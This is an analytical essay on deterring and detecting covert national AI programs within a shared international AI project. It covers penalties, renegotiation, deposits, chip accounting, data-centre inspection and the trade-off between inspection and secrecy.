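These experiments give some reason to think that the penalty paradox is weaker in practice than in theory. But the inspectors in Leipzig earned only about ten euros each, including a show-up fee. Governments have far more at stake and can pay analysts to work out what the other side will do, which might bring their behavior closer to what the theory predicts, but they don't get 30 rounds of practice. A bigger difference is that the laboratory imposed the fine automatically whenever an inspector caught a thief. Nobody had to decide whether punishing was worth the trouble, so the experiments are evidence about the effect of a penalty's size, not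 about whether governments would impose it.

### Why a violation might go unpunished

Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem while diplomats were negotiating a nuclear test ban. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains from cheating. He developed the argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* that Iklé thought even very reliable inspection would fail against a state that believed it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction."

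In the running example, a member whose partners find its program and do nothing gets 85, just as if they had never found it. Deterrence therefore requires that the chance of detection, multiplied by the chance that the partners respond to what they find, be at least 50 percent. If inspectors find 80 percent of secret programs in time, the partners must respond to at least 62.5 percent of the programs they find. If they respond only half the time, even certain detection is barely enough.

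One reason governments may not punish a violation is that the evidence is doubtful. Inspectors might find a warehouse full of chips without being able to show who controls them or what they have been computing. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would regard as authoritative and impartial. Roberts adds that governments sometimes find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing anyone. A shared project would be especially vulnerable to such disputes if its best evidence came from one member's spies, since that member might refuse to reveal its sources.

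Better detection can therefore fail to strengthen deterrence. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* points out that better technology for tracing cyberattacks strengthens deterrence only if it makes the victim more willing to retaliate. The same condition applies to satellites that pick out many more suspicious buildings without showing which of them contain secret programs. The partners would have more suspicions to argue about and might act on fewer of them.

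Partners also differ in how much they care about a violation. Roberts notes that a violation of a treaty with many parties may pose little threat to most of them, so those that feel threatened struggle to build a coalition. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, studied four agreements that states had violated. In three, the violator generally cared far more about cheating than the others cared about stopping it. They also conclude that agreements are easier to enforce between two states than among many. Their evidence for this is thin, because only one of the four cases ended in a peaceful return to compliance, and that was the only purely bilateral one. Wider membership could still plausibly make enforcement harder for a project with nine founders, where one member's secret program might alarm its main rival but hardly trouble the rest.

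Finally, responding to a violation may harm the injured state more than the violation did. Iklé expected that an injured state would sometimes hold back because it cared more about protecting its long-term policies than about punishing a past violation. In a shared AI project, the obvious policy to protect is the project itself.

Iklé also distinguished responses that only restore the military situation that would have existed without an agreement from those that go further. A state that expects only restoration can reason, in his words, "heads you lose, tails we're even." Suppose a member of the shared project would get 0 if the project had never existed. If its partners only return it to that position, R rises from −25 to 0, and the required chance of detection rises from 50 to 65 percent. Iklé thought that to deter violations, states must show they are ready for a "double sacrifice" of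 spending more on defense and risking a sharper military competition.

### What could the partners do?

The −25 also assumes that the secret program ends when the partners find it. If they cut off every benefit but the program continues and succeeds, the member gets 55 from the program, which is more than the 30 it would get as its share by complying. Losing that share would then not deter the member, even if detection were certain.

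A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defending its proposed ban on superintelligence, distinguishes deterrence by denial, which prevents the forbidden program from succeeding, from deterrence by punishment, which penalizes the state for trying. A shared project therefore needs a penalty that either stops the program or outweighs what the state would gain if it succeeded. The judgments in this table are rough and assume that the cheating state is a major member of the project but not the dominant one.

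| Penalty | Who bears the cost | How soon it takes effect | Would the partners do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended access to models | Mostly the cheat | Within hours | Probably |
| Forfeited income | The cheat; the partners may gain | At the next payment | Probably, perhaps too readily |
| Expulsion | The cheat, and partners that need its money or staff | Weeks to months | Less likely the more they need it |
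| Economic sanctions | Both sides | Months to years | Some would, and support may fade |
| Resumed racing | Everyone | Months | Doubtful if a race is very dangerous |
| Force against data centers | Both sides, with a risk of war | Hours or days once they know the site | Doubtful against a nuclear power |

The partners are most willing to use the penalties at the top of the table, which are also the least likely to stop a secret program. Suspending access would slow a program that relied on the project's models to write its code or produce its training data, but would do little to a program that had its own models. Forfeited income is unusual because it can leave the partners better off, which makes the threat believable but brings back the risk that they convict in order to profit.

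Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and doubted that governments would maintain them. Sanctions also work slowly. If a secret program will succeed in nine months, a trade embargo that starts to hurt in the second year comes too late to stop it and can only punish the violator. An embargo on chips might be more effective if the program still needs to buy them.

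Partners could deny a cheat its advantage by resuming the race, if they can move fast enough. But in Gan's model, if racing is dangerous enough, a country does better to let a cheat win than to race it, and the cheat can foresee this.

Force is the most direct form of denial. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* describes large data centers as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, since an attacker can shut one down by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators. The difficulty is that the other state might retaliate militarily. MIRI's proposal escalates from diplomacy and sanctions to destroying AI infrastructure, and the team expects governments to go that far. The team reasons that leaders who believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone would treat an attack as self-defense, even at that risk.

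That reasoning fits a ban better than a shared project. Partners who are building frontier AI themselves evidently don't think all such systems must be stopped whatever the consequences. They would have to be convinced that the secret program was much more dangerous than their own before they would bomb a country whose scientists work alongside theirs.

Some strategists would have states openly build the capacity for sabotage and announce in advance which steps would follow which provocations. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* presents the case that if rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to build superintelligence alone, states could build it only on terms they had at least tacitly agreed on. But this depends on the threat of sabotage being credible.

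### Plan A's mutual vulnerability

Plan A tries to make the threat credible by putting each country's data centers within easy reach of its rival, with Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. The AI Futures Project calls the result "mutually assured compute destruction," because a country that destroys its rival's computing capacity must expect to lose its own. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* that the purpose is to keep a state that abandons the deal from seizing a decisive advantage in computing.

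This penalty would quickly stop the work on every chip it reached. It would not reach a secret program, because the rival cannot destroy chips in an undeclared data center. It might even help the cheat. Suppose a country has hidden 1 percent of its chips. Before the destruction, its secret program is small compared with what its rival is running. Afterward, the hidden chips could be most of what the two countries have left. Mutual vulnerability is a better defense against open withdrawal, which relies on declared chips, than against secret programs.

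*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also argues that no instrument can warn of dangerous AI as clearly as radar can warn both sides of incoming nuclear missiles. The decision to destroy the data centers might depend on a panel of experts who disagree. A government could also use the threat for other ends. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, for example, China might gain by wrecking both countries' supplies. Leaders who foresee this may refuse to sign. One of Plan A's writers at the AI Futures Project replied that transparency and mutual vulnerability would still be a significant improvement on the present, and invited critics to suggest a better structure.

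In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that vulnerability brings stability, and objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests. A host government might refuse to let anyone blow up a data center on its land, or demand a lot in return for permission.

A shared project has an advantage over a bare deal between two powers. Its members already have a procedure for making joint decisions and benefits they can suspend, so they could respond to a small violation with a penalty well short of destruction.

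### Benefits that the partners can't take back

The size of this penalty depends on how much of those benefits the partners can withdraw. They can stop access and future payments, but not the use of knowledge they have already shared. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one reader asked how the deal would survive if both governments knew a very efficient way to build superintelligence, since each could then use it in secret.

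Suppose first that nothing leaks into the secret program, so that the only problem is what a caught member gets to keep. If the partners can withdraw a fraction f of its share, a caught member keeps (1 − f)sV and loses the program's cost k and the penalty P. The member complies if

sV ≥ [(1 − p)(B − k) − p(P + k)] / (pf).

In the running example, B − k is 55 and P + k is 25. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the right-hand side is 15/(0.5f), or 30/f. A 30 percent share is enough if the partners can withdraw everything, but the required share is 60 percent if they can withdraw only half.

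| Part of the share that partners can withdraw | Share needed at 50% detection | Share needed at 60% detection |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 12% |
| Three quarters | 40% | 16% |
| Half | 60% | 23% |
| A quarter | No share is enough | 47% |

Giving the member a larger share still helps, because the partners can withdraw part of it if the member is caught cheating. The part they can't withdraw makes membership more attractive but doesn't deter cheating, because that part has the same value whether the member complies, cheats successfully or gets caught.

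Even money becomes harder to withdraw as time passes. If the member receives its 30 units in ten equal annual payments, it has 30 to lose before the first payment, and a 50 percent chance of detection deters it. After five years it has only 15 to lose, because what it has already received no longer affects its choice. The required chance of detection rises to 55/95, or 58 percent, and before the final payment it reaches 66 percent. A project that pays its members steadily and inspects them equally well each year may therefore deter cheating at first and then gradually stop deterring it.

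### Expulsion and forgiveness

Expelling a member for a serious violation releases it from its promises. It no longer has to admit inspectors or limit its training runs, and it can bring its secret program into the open, hire freely and buy more chips. If racing openly is worth 10 to it after all its losses, R is 10 instead of −25, and the required chance of detection rises to 73 percent. If racing openly is worth 30 or more, the threat doesn't deter the member, which might even welcome expulsion as a way out.

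A better rule might be to suspend the member's benefits while keeping its obligations in force, including inspections. The member could still leave, but only openly, and its partners could treat leaving during a suspension as a further violation. They would need to have a further penalty available for that, such as a chip embargo. Expulsion is also hard to apply to a dominant member. In Forethought's plan, the eight smaller founders could hardly outvote the United States to expel it.

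Partners may also prefer to make a new deal with the cheat. NSI's *Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019) notes that the best response after an attack may differ from the threat that works best beforehand. Suppose the partners would lose 20 units in funding and added danger if they expelled the cheat, but only 5 if they settled. Under the settlement, the cheat closes its secret data center and keeps enough of its share to end up with 15 after subtracting its wasted spending. Everyone prefers this to expulsion, so the partners settle. A member that foresees the settlement expects 15 if it gets caught, instead of the −25 it would get from expulsion, so it takes a 79 percent chance of detection to deter it.

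Game theorists call a penalty renegotiation-proof if, when the time comes to impose it, there is no settlement that all the parties would prefer. Forfeited income comes closest to meeting this definition, because the partners give up money if they forgive the cheat. Resumed racing is furthest from meeting it, because racing harms the partners too, so they would prefer almost any settlement that ends the secret program.

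Forgiveness can still be useful, because a member that expects ruin if its program is discovered has every reason to finish quickly, while one that expects leniency might stop. The partners could limit leniency to members that confess before inspectors find anything. This would give a new government a way to end a program it had inherited, without rewarding members that waited to see whether they would be caught.

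### Deposits, delayed payments and fixed penalties

A deposit can make up for benefits that the partners can't withdraw. Each member places something valuable, such as money or chips, with an outside party and forfeits the deposit if caught cheating. In the example where a member with a 30 percent share keeps half of it, a deposit of 15 units brings R back down to −25, and a 50 percent chance of detection is again enough. Plan A's foreign data centers work similarly, except that the rival can destroy them itself.

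Deposits are most useful for deterring small members, but they also burden those members most. If a member had a 2 percent share and the same temptation and other losses as in the running example, the partners would need a deposit of 28 units to deter it at the same chance of detection. That is fourteen times what its share is worth. A 2.5 percent chance of losing the deposit to an uncorrected false alarm would mean an expected loss of 0.7 units, more than a third of the share's value. A poor country might reasonably decline to join.

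The project could instead provide half of the 30 units of benefits in annual installments and withhold the rest until the end of the tenth year. Deterrence would then require a 57 percent chance of detection before the final benefits were delivered, rather than 66 percent. The partners could also start with benefits that are easy to suspend, such as access to models, and share training methods only with members that had passed inspections for several years.

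Members will discount delayed benefits if they doubt the project will last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives two discouraging precedents. Russia and the United States let their New START nuclear treaty lapse in 2026, three years after tensions over Ukraine led to its suspension, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If the member thought there was an even chance of the project collapsing before it made the last payment, the threshold would be 62 percent, and delay would lose about half its benefit. The partners could reduce this fear by putting the money in an outside account from the start, which would make the delayed payment something like a deposit.

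Agreeing on penalties in advance deals more directly with the temptation to settle. Koch and colleagues advise governments to identify likely violations and decide how they would respond to each. They admit that a government may not want others to know it is preparing for its partners to cheat, but they consider the warning essential to deterrence. A project could also make penalties the default. Once an independent panel confirmed a violation, the member would automatically lose its access and income, and restoring them would require a large majority of the partners. A government that wanted to protect the violator would have to vote openly to lift the penalty, and disagreement among the partners would leave it in place.

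Automatic rules suit penalties that the partners can undo. If the panel turns out to be wrong, they can restore access and repay lost income with interest, but they can't reverse the bombing of a data center or a war. The milder penalties may also deter more. Suppose inspectors find 80 percent of secret programs in time. If the partners impose the ordinary penalty, with R at −25, in 90 percent of those cases, the member faces a 72 percent chance of punishment, and 50 percent is enough to deter it. A drastic penalty that lowers R to −80 requires only a 33 percent chance. But if the partners were willing to impose it in only 40 percent of those cases, the member would face a 32 percent chance and would cheat. The ordinary penalty still has to end the secret program, so the rules should also require the member to open the site to inspectors and shut it down.

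A rule can still fail against a member strong enough to ignore it. The United States could keep using data centers on its own soil whatever the panel decided, unless the other founders' kill switches worked without American help. Those founders would have to test the switches in advance, and a real test requires shutting down a data center.

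## How likely is a secret AI program to be found?

Partners in a shared project can set the penalties and shares, but the chance of detection depends mostly on how hard it is to hide a frontier AI program. In the running example, that chance must be at least 50 percent. Nobody has measured it, because no inspectorate has searched for such a program. The evidence consists of estimates of how many chips a state could hide, engineering studies of inspection methods, and the experience of researchers who track ordinary data centers.

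### What a secret program has to hide

A secret program needs chips, electricity, buildings, staff and knowledge. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that inspectors would start with the chips because they are much harder to hide than data or algorithms. The computing used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and the machines that do it fill large buildings.

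In a side story to Plan A, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents (the unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip) when the world has some 200 million. That is 0.25 percent of the total, but it would be a large installation. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the 15 million in use in January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.67 kilowatts each. At that rate, the hidden program would draw about 330 megawatts, around 3 percent of New York City's peak demand. Newer chips do more work per watt, so by 2029 it might need much less power.

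| What the program needs | What could reveal it | Main difficulty for inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, factory audits, counts at declared sites | A small error in a huge total is enough to hide a program |
| Electricity | Grid data, power plant output, waste heat | The program may have its own power supply |
| Buildings | Satellite images, permits, suppliers | Images don't show who is computing what |
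| Staff | Whistleblowers, interviews, spies | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Knowledge | Specialists who vanish from public work | Anyone can read a published method |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into checking that known data centers do only what their owners declare and checking that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. The methods for the first job are mostly useless for the second.

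### Checking the data centers everyone knows about

A member could run its secret program inside a declared data center, disguised as ordinary work. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to detect this. The chips could log what they do. Network taps could copy the data passing between chips, so that a trusted computer can compare it with the declared work. Or sensors could measure quantities such as power use, to check that the declared work fully accounts for the readings.

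None of the three is ready to use against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade them until engineers make substantial progress on problems such as building tamper-proof enclosures and writing software that can recognize a disguised training run. Some existing chips may be too insecure to monitor from within, and their owners would then have to replace them. The researchers found a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified, but they relied on published research and 18 expert interviews, not trials against people trying to cheat.

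*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar view under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. It still expects that states could verify rules about data center computing after about five years of serious effort, though they can't today. It rates agreements to pool resources as verifiable already, since members of a joint institution would naturally see how it uses their contributions.

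A shared project involves both kinds of agreement. The partners could check today how their pooled chips and money are used, but they couldn't yet check what each member does in the rest of its data centers. They would need that second check to verify that members are keeping their promise not to run a separate program.

Engineers have since worked out some of the details. Naci Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) estimates that taps on the links between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's price. Taps on the much heavier traffic inside it would probably have to be phased in. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the taps record enough to trace each forward pass (one run of data through a model) to a particular machine and time. Separate trusted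 computers then repeat some of the work to see whether the results match.

How often inspectors look also matters. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo worries that a company audited once a month could do as it liked between visits. He also worries that a small group of auditors might mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research. Plan A would therefore publish the logs of declared data centers as the work happens, so that rival companies and foreign governments could read them too.

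If all this works, it will push cheats toward undeclared sites, where there are no taps or sensors. Baker and colleagues mention one technical method that could work there too. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless they keep receiving proof of compliance, which would make a stolen chip useless. But this would not affect the tens of millions of chips already sold.

### Counting the chips

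Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. As Astral Codex Ten explains, Plan A would put auditors in those factories to ensure that every new chip goes to a licensed data center. To find existing chips, investigators would work through the customer records of Nvidia and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of them. Plan A estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips.

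That would be remarkably accurate bookkeeping, but it might not be good enough. If the world has 200 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5 percent is 3 million, six times the size of the program in the side story. Most of the missing chips would presumably belong to small companies, or would have been scrapped or recorded wrongly, but an inspector can't use the accounts to distinguish them from half a million chips in a secret program.

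Smuggling gives some idea of how well anyone tracks AI chips today. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At the median rate, and if every chip were as good as an H100, smugglers could supply 500,000 in about three and a half years. The wide range is as worrying as the median, because it means the exporting country couldn't tell within a factor of ten how many chips it had lost.

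Under an agreement, both superpowers would be policing the factories, so smuggling chips should become harder. But a state can start hiding chips before the agreement takes effect, and Plan A assumes that the state would start a year ahead. Partners who expect to negotiate a shared project should therefore begin keeping records well before they sign the agreement.

Auditors get a second chance to find a secret program through chip accounting if the program is slow. One critic of Plan A points out that most AI chips probably fail after about five years of use. A program that needed ten years would have to replace nearly all of its chips while auditors controlled the supply of new ones.

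### Looking for buildings and power

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images and permits. According to its collection *AI data centers*, the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. In September 2026, the group's public database covered 86 sites with about 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. In November, the group estimated that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, so outsiders can measure a Chinese site fairly well once they know where it is.

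The chance of finding a secret data center could be lower or higher than 44 percent. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group finds sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media, its own earlier research and satellite images. Companies usually want investors and customers to know what they are building. A government hiding a program would make no announcement, and searchers would have to find it among all the other large buildings in the country. But the 44 percent figure comes from a small group using public sources, while intelligence agencies have better satellites and can also intercept messages.

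Large data centers are much more likely to be found than small ones. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that data centers under 100 megawatts are less likely to be reported, though together they could add up to a lot of computing. A 330-megawatt site would be well above that level, but splitting its chips evenly among four sites would bring each one below it. Splitting them would make training harder, though Harack and colleagues assume that the penalty may soon be small. It would also require more builders, guards and deliveries, any of which might attract attention.

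Satellites are also better at finding buildings than at showing what happens inside them. Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who is using it or how much. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore treats images as one method among several.

Electricity records would help inspectors find the program if it bought its power from the public grid. In the Plan A side story, the Chinese government puts its program underneath a hydroelectric station, so the power doesn't have to go through the grid. Inspectors could in principle compare the water passing through the turbines with the electricity sold, but someone would first have to suspect that dam.

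### People who might talk

Baker and colleagues propose three methods that depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could use all three now, but Baker and colleagues describe their effectiveness as unclear, since it depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

It is hard to be more precise because the probability of discovery depends heavily on how likely each person is to give the program away. Suppose that 500 people know about a program, that the partners have nine months to find it, and that each person independently has the same chance of exposing it. If that chance is 0.01 percent a year, the probability of a leak within those nine months is 4 percent. At 0.1 percent a year it is 31 percent, and at 1 percent it is 98 percent. Nobody can tell which of these rates is right for an AI program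 in a country with a strong security service, yet whether cheating is worth the risk depends on it.

A secret program may also need fewer engineers if AI systems do more of the programming and research, but it will still need people to build and maintain the site.

A shared project can make a secret program easier to detect than an ordinary treaty would, because its researchers know one another and who is good at what. If forty specialists from one country left within a few months for vaguely described government jobs, their former colleagues would notice. Inspectors could ask to interview the specialists who left, and a government with nothing to hide would have little reason to refuse.

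Intelligence agencies could search for all the program's ingredients without anyone's permission. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that these agencies develop ways to monitor computing that don't rely on cooperation. But Harack and colleagues think such methods can show only a state's general activities, such as its investments in chips and power, and can't reliably reveal the computing itself.

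### How the methods add up

Suppose the partners rely on chip accounting, satellite images and informants, and each method has a 30 percent chance of finding a given program in time. If the methods are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. The partners therefore have about a 66 percent chance of finding the program in time, which is more than enough to deter the member in the running example.

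Real detection methods will tend to fail together, because a state that is good at hiding chips is probably also good at hiding buildings and controlling its staff. Suppose each method has a 10 percent chance of finding a program run by a careful state and a 50 percent chance of finding one run by a careless state. If half of the states that might cheat are careful and half are careless, each method still succeeds 30 percent of the time on average.

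| How much states differ | Chance of finding a careful state | Chance of finding a careless state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (30% per method for everyone) | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 10% or 50% per method | 27% | 88% | 57% |
| 0% or 60% per method | 0% | 94% | 47% |

The average is also the wrong number for deterrence, because a government has a fair idea of how good its own security services are. A careful state will put its chance of being caught at 27 percent and will cheat, even though the average is above 50 percent. The inspections deter only the careless state, which would probably have been caught anyway. To deter every member, partners have to estimate their chance of finding a program run by the member best at hiding one.

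Baker and colleagues say that their six methods are largely independent, and that each could verify compliance alone if fully developed. That seems reasonable for methods such as network taps and staff interviews, since a broken tap doesn't make an engineer less likely to reveal a violation in an interview. But the taps and power sensors don't work against a hidden data center unless they are part of tamper-proof servers, and chips that need proof of compliance help only once they have replaced the chips already sold. Until then, only the three methods that involve people are left, and a well-guarded program could defeat all of them at once.

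Combining methods also produces more false alarms. If each of three independent methods wrongly flags an honest member 2.5 percent of the time, at least one of them will do so 7.3 percent of the time. If the partners act only when at least two methods flag a member, the false alarm rate falls to 0.2 percent, but the chance of detection also falls, from 66 to 22 percent.

A better approach is to use one method to direct another. A suspicious electricity reading is weak evidence of cheating, but the partners can use it to decide where to point a satellite and which building to ask to visit. A thorough visit will rule out most false alarms, while keeping the chance of finding a real program close to the chance that at least one method raises suspicion. This works only if the suspected member has promised to admit inspectors at short notice.

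### How large a program could stay hidden?

The most detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), a post by a member of the team, quotes the central one. According to this estimate, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could acquire 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, assuming that the United States also did its job well. The range is given an 80 percent chance of containing the true figure. With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million of them. The median is 1.5 million, three times the number in the side story.

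These figures describe how many chips a state could collect and don't measure how likely the program is to be found afterward. A co-author confirmed in the discussion that the 1.5 million figure makes no allowance for detection. "Unambiguous" is also a demanding standard. The United States might strongly suspect a much smaller program and still be unable to persuade its partners.

Plan A gives only qualitative judgments about later detection. It states with high confidence that nobody could still be hiding such a program by 2040, citing expected improvements in lie detectors and in ways of inspecting computers without exposing private data. Even without those improvements, it says that a program of 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be found by then, but with less confidence. The post adds that team members had different intuitions about covert programs and that substantial uncertainty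 remains.

The critic who raised the problem of chips wearing out is less worried, and puts the chance that spies would uncover a covert program at over 70 percent. That estimate applies if the superpowers have dismantled the factories that make advanced chips. Governments that had gone that far would presumably search harder than the members of a shared project, which still want AI. The members also have huge numbers of legitimate chips among which a secret program could hide.

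Plan A can tolerate a good deal of uncertainty because it expects a hidden program to be slow. In the scenario, the declared projects pause about a year short of superintelligence, yet the hidden program doesn't get there until around 2044. One reader asked why a year's work should take more than ten years. Plan A attributes the delay to computing capacity. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, 200 times as many as the hidden program has.

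A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the relationship between computing capacity and progress. If progress were proportional to capacity, a year of work would take the hidden program 200 years. If it rose with the square root of capacity, the same work would take 14 years, which is close to the scenario. If it rose only with the cube root, so that extra chips helped less, the work would take about six years. The table applies the last two rules to programs of different sizes and bases their power needs on chips from early 2026. Plan A's model is more complicated.

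| H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Power | Time for one year's progress (square root) | Time for one year's progress (cube root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 67 MW | 32 years | 10 years |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 330 MW | 14 years | 6 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 1,000 MW | 8 years | 4 years |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 1,900 MW | 6 years | 3 years |

A bigger program is therefore more dangerous but easier to find. Inspectors have decades to find the smallest program in the table under one rule and ten years under the other. The most worrying program is probably a mid-sized one, large enough to succeed within several years but small enough to fit into sites that don't stand out.

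The critic adds that others might discover a program even after it succeeds. To make use of its AI, the state would have to build factories, robots and weapons, which would be visible, unless the AI could conquer the world without them. The critic admits that this is less reassuring in a world like Plan A's, where the secret AI could take over existing robots and data centers.

### When better algorithms shrink the target

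All of these estimates depend on how much computing a dangerous program needs, and better algorithms keep reducing that amount. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a dangerous program needs 1.5 million H100-equivalents today, and that inspectors can reliably find any program with more than 100,000. If the requirement halves every year and the inspectors' methods stay the same, then in just under four years a dangerous program could be too small for them to find reliably. If the requirement halves every six months, this would take just under two years.

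Astral Codex Ten argues that once somebody can train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, any state could be hiding a few such machines. It treats this as a limit on any agreement between states that don't trust each other.

A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* thinks the limit could already be close. On a common estimate, a human brain does about as much computing as a single H100. If a program with 1.5 million H100s discovered an algorithm as efficient as the brain, it might therefore run a vast number of humanlike minds at high speed. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes the reply that breakthroughs that let a system work with far less computing than the leading ones use have been rare, and that there is no reason to expect them to become more common under Plan A.

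Under Plan A, a hidden program wouldn't have to make breakthroughs itself, though the reply may be right about how often they happen. Developers publish all their research, so a secret program can use every discovery made in the open. In the scenario, for example, a company finds a way for models to keep learning while they work, and the AI Futures Project admits that this would be "a huge gift" to any covert program.

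Plan A proposes limiting the damage from leaks by steering companies toward improvements that are hard to transfer. A new training algorithm fits in a short paper, whereas an enormous library of practice tasks or a method that works only with millions of chips is of little use to a small hidden program. Plan A also calls for most progress to come from adding chips, since a leak of information doesn't give a secret program more of them. A shared project could adopt the same policy, which would reduce leaks and, because a dangerous program would still have to be large, keep the chance of detection up.

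In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo argues more generally that anyone who believes a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should also believe that the declared projects could do it in a few months, since they have so much more computing power. Fear of covert programs is then mostly a reason to fear the present race. This is a good answer to people who cite secret programs as an argument against any agreement. It offers less reassurance to partners who have already agreed to pause, because their extra computing power protects them only if they find the secret program and restart their own work before it finishes.

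Destroying the declared chips, as in mutually assured compute destruction, would remove even that protection. One of Plan A's authors makes this point against a proposal to dismantle the chip industry. After ten years of work on algorithms, a hidden program with 100,000 chips could be close to automating AI research while everyone else had stopped.

### What inspectors may not be allowed to see

Partners could raise the chance of detection by letting inspectors go anywhere and read anything, but states seldom accept this, even when they intend to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is the monitoring it needs. Inspections have to reveal enough to assure a rival that a state is complying, but the same information may help the rival attack or compete with that state. If the least monitoring that would reassure the rival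 is more than the state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even though both would prefer one. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's weapons programs after the Gulf War, great-power competition in the 1920s and 1930s, and the Cold War.

In the running example, suppose that inspection harms a member by exposing some of its secrets, whether or not the member is cheating. This harm lowers C, T and R by the same amount, so the detection probability needed to deter the member stays at 50 percent. But it does affect the member's decision whether to join at all. Suppose the member could get 10 by staying out.

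| Inspections | Chance of detection | Cost in lost secrets | Value of joining and complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30% | 5 | 25 | The member joins and cheats |
| Medium | 50% | 15 | 15 | The member joins and complies |
| Heavy | 70% | 25 | 5 | The member stays out |

An agreement is barely possible here. If medium inspections reduced the member's payoff by 22 instead of 15, joining and complying would be worth 8, and no level of inspection would both attract the member and deter it from cheating. Partners could then make progress by finding inspection methods that reveal less for the same chance of detection, or by making membership more valuable.

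AI data centers hold many secrets of this kind. Inspectors might learn how a company trains its models, what its customers are doing, or how an army plans to use AI. Even a list of addresses is sensitive, because a rival could use it to choose targets. Harack and colleagues call the trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements. They assume that spies and soldiers will use AI for secret work, and that a future treaty might have to cover that work too.

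They think engineering can solve much of the problem for declared data centers. Two rivals could build a data center, perhaps in a neutral country, and both check it down to the hardware. Each could then send it encrypted records of its own computing, and the data center would report only whether the work had broken a rule, so no human inspector would need to see the model or the data. States could also keep AI chips away from military bases and other places they don't want foreigners to visit.

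Encryption can't help an inspector who wants to know whether a mountain contains a data center. The obvious way for the state to prove that it doesn't is to let the inspector in. If the mountain contains missiles or a command post, the state will refuse, and its partners can't tell whether it is protecting a military secret or hiding a data center. Simple physical measurements might help. On the earlier figures, 100,000 H100-equivalents draw about 67 megawatts and release nearly all of it as heat. A meter showing that a site uses 2 megawatts would rule out a program of that size without revealing what the site is for. But the state would have to allow the meter, and the partners would have to trust that no other power line led inside.

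Members of a shared project have less to hide from one another about AI than rivals do, because their researchers already work on the same models. But their military secrets are as sensitive as ever. The project therefore helps more with inspecting known data centers than with searching for hidden ones, which is harder.

### Is a monopoly easier to monitor?

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that an International Monopoly would need lighter monitoring because any frontier training outside the project is a violation, so inspectors need only establish that such training is happening.

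Once inspectors find a data center running frontier-scale training, they have proof of cheating, whatever the model is for. The partners don't need to examine its code or debate its safety, so members have to expose fewer secrets. A joint response should also be more likely, since the partners have less to argue about.

The advantage shrinks if members keep large data centers of their own, as they would under any realistic plan. Companies and hospitals need data centers to run their AI services, but the same chips can train a new model, so inspectors would still have to tell the two uses apart. Forethought's plan also lets members train models using up to 10²⁷ operations without permission. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at 40 percent of full speed would take more than nine months to reach the limit. Inspectors would have to add up months of computing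 to find out whether a member had passed it, much as they would under agreed limits, and check that the member hadn't split one large run into several that looked legal.

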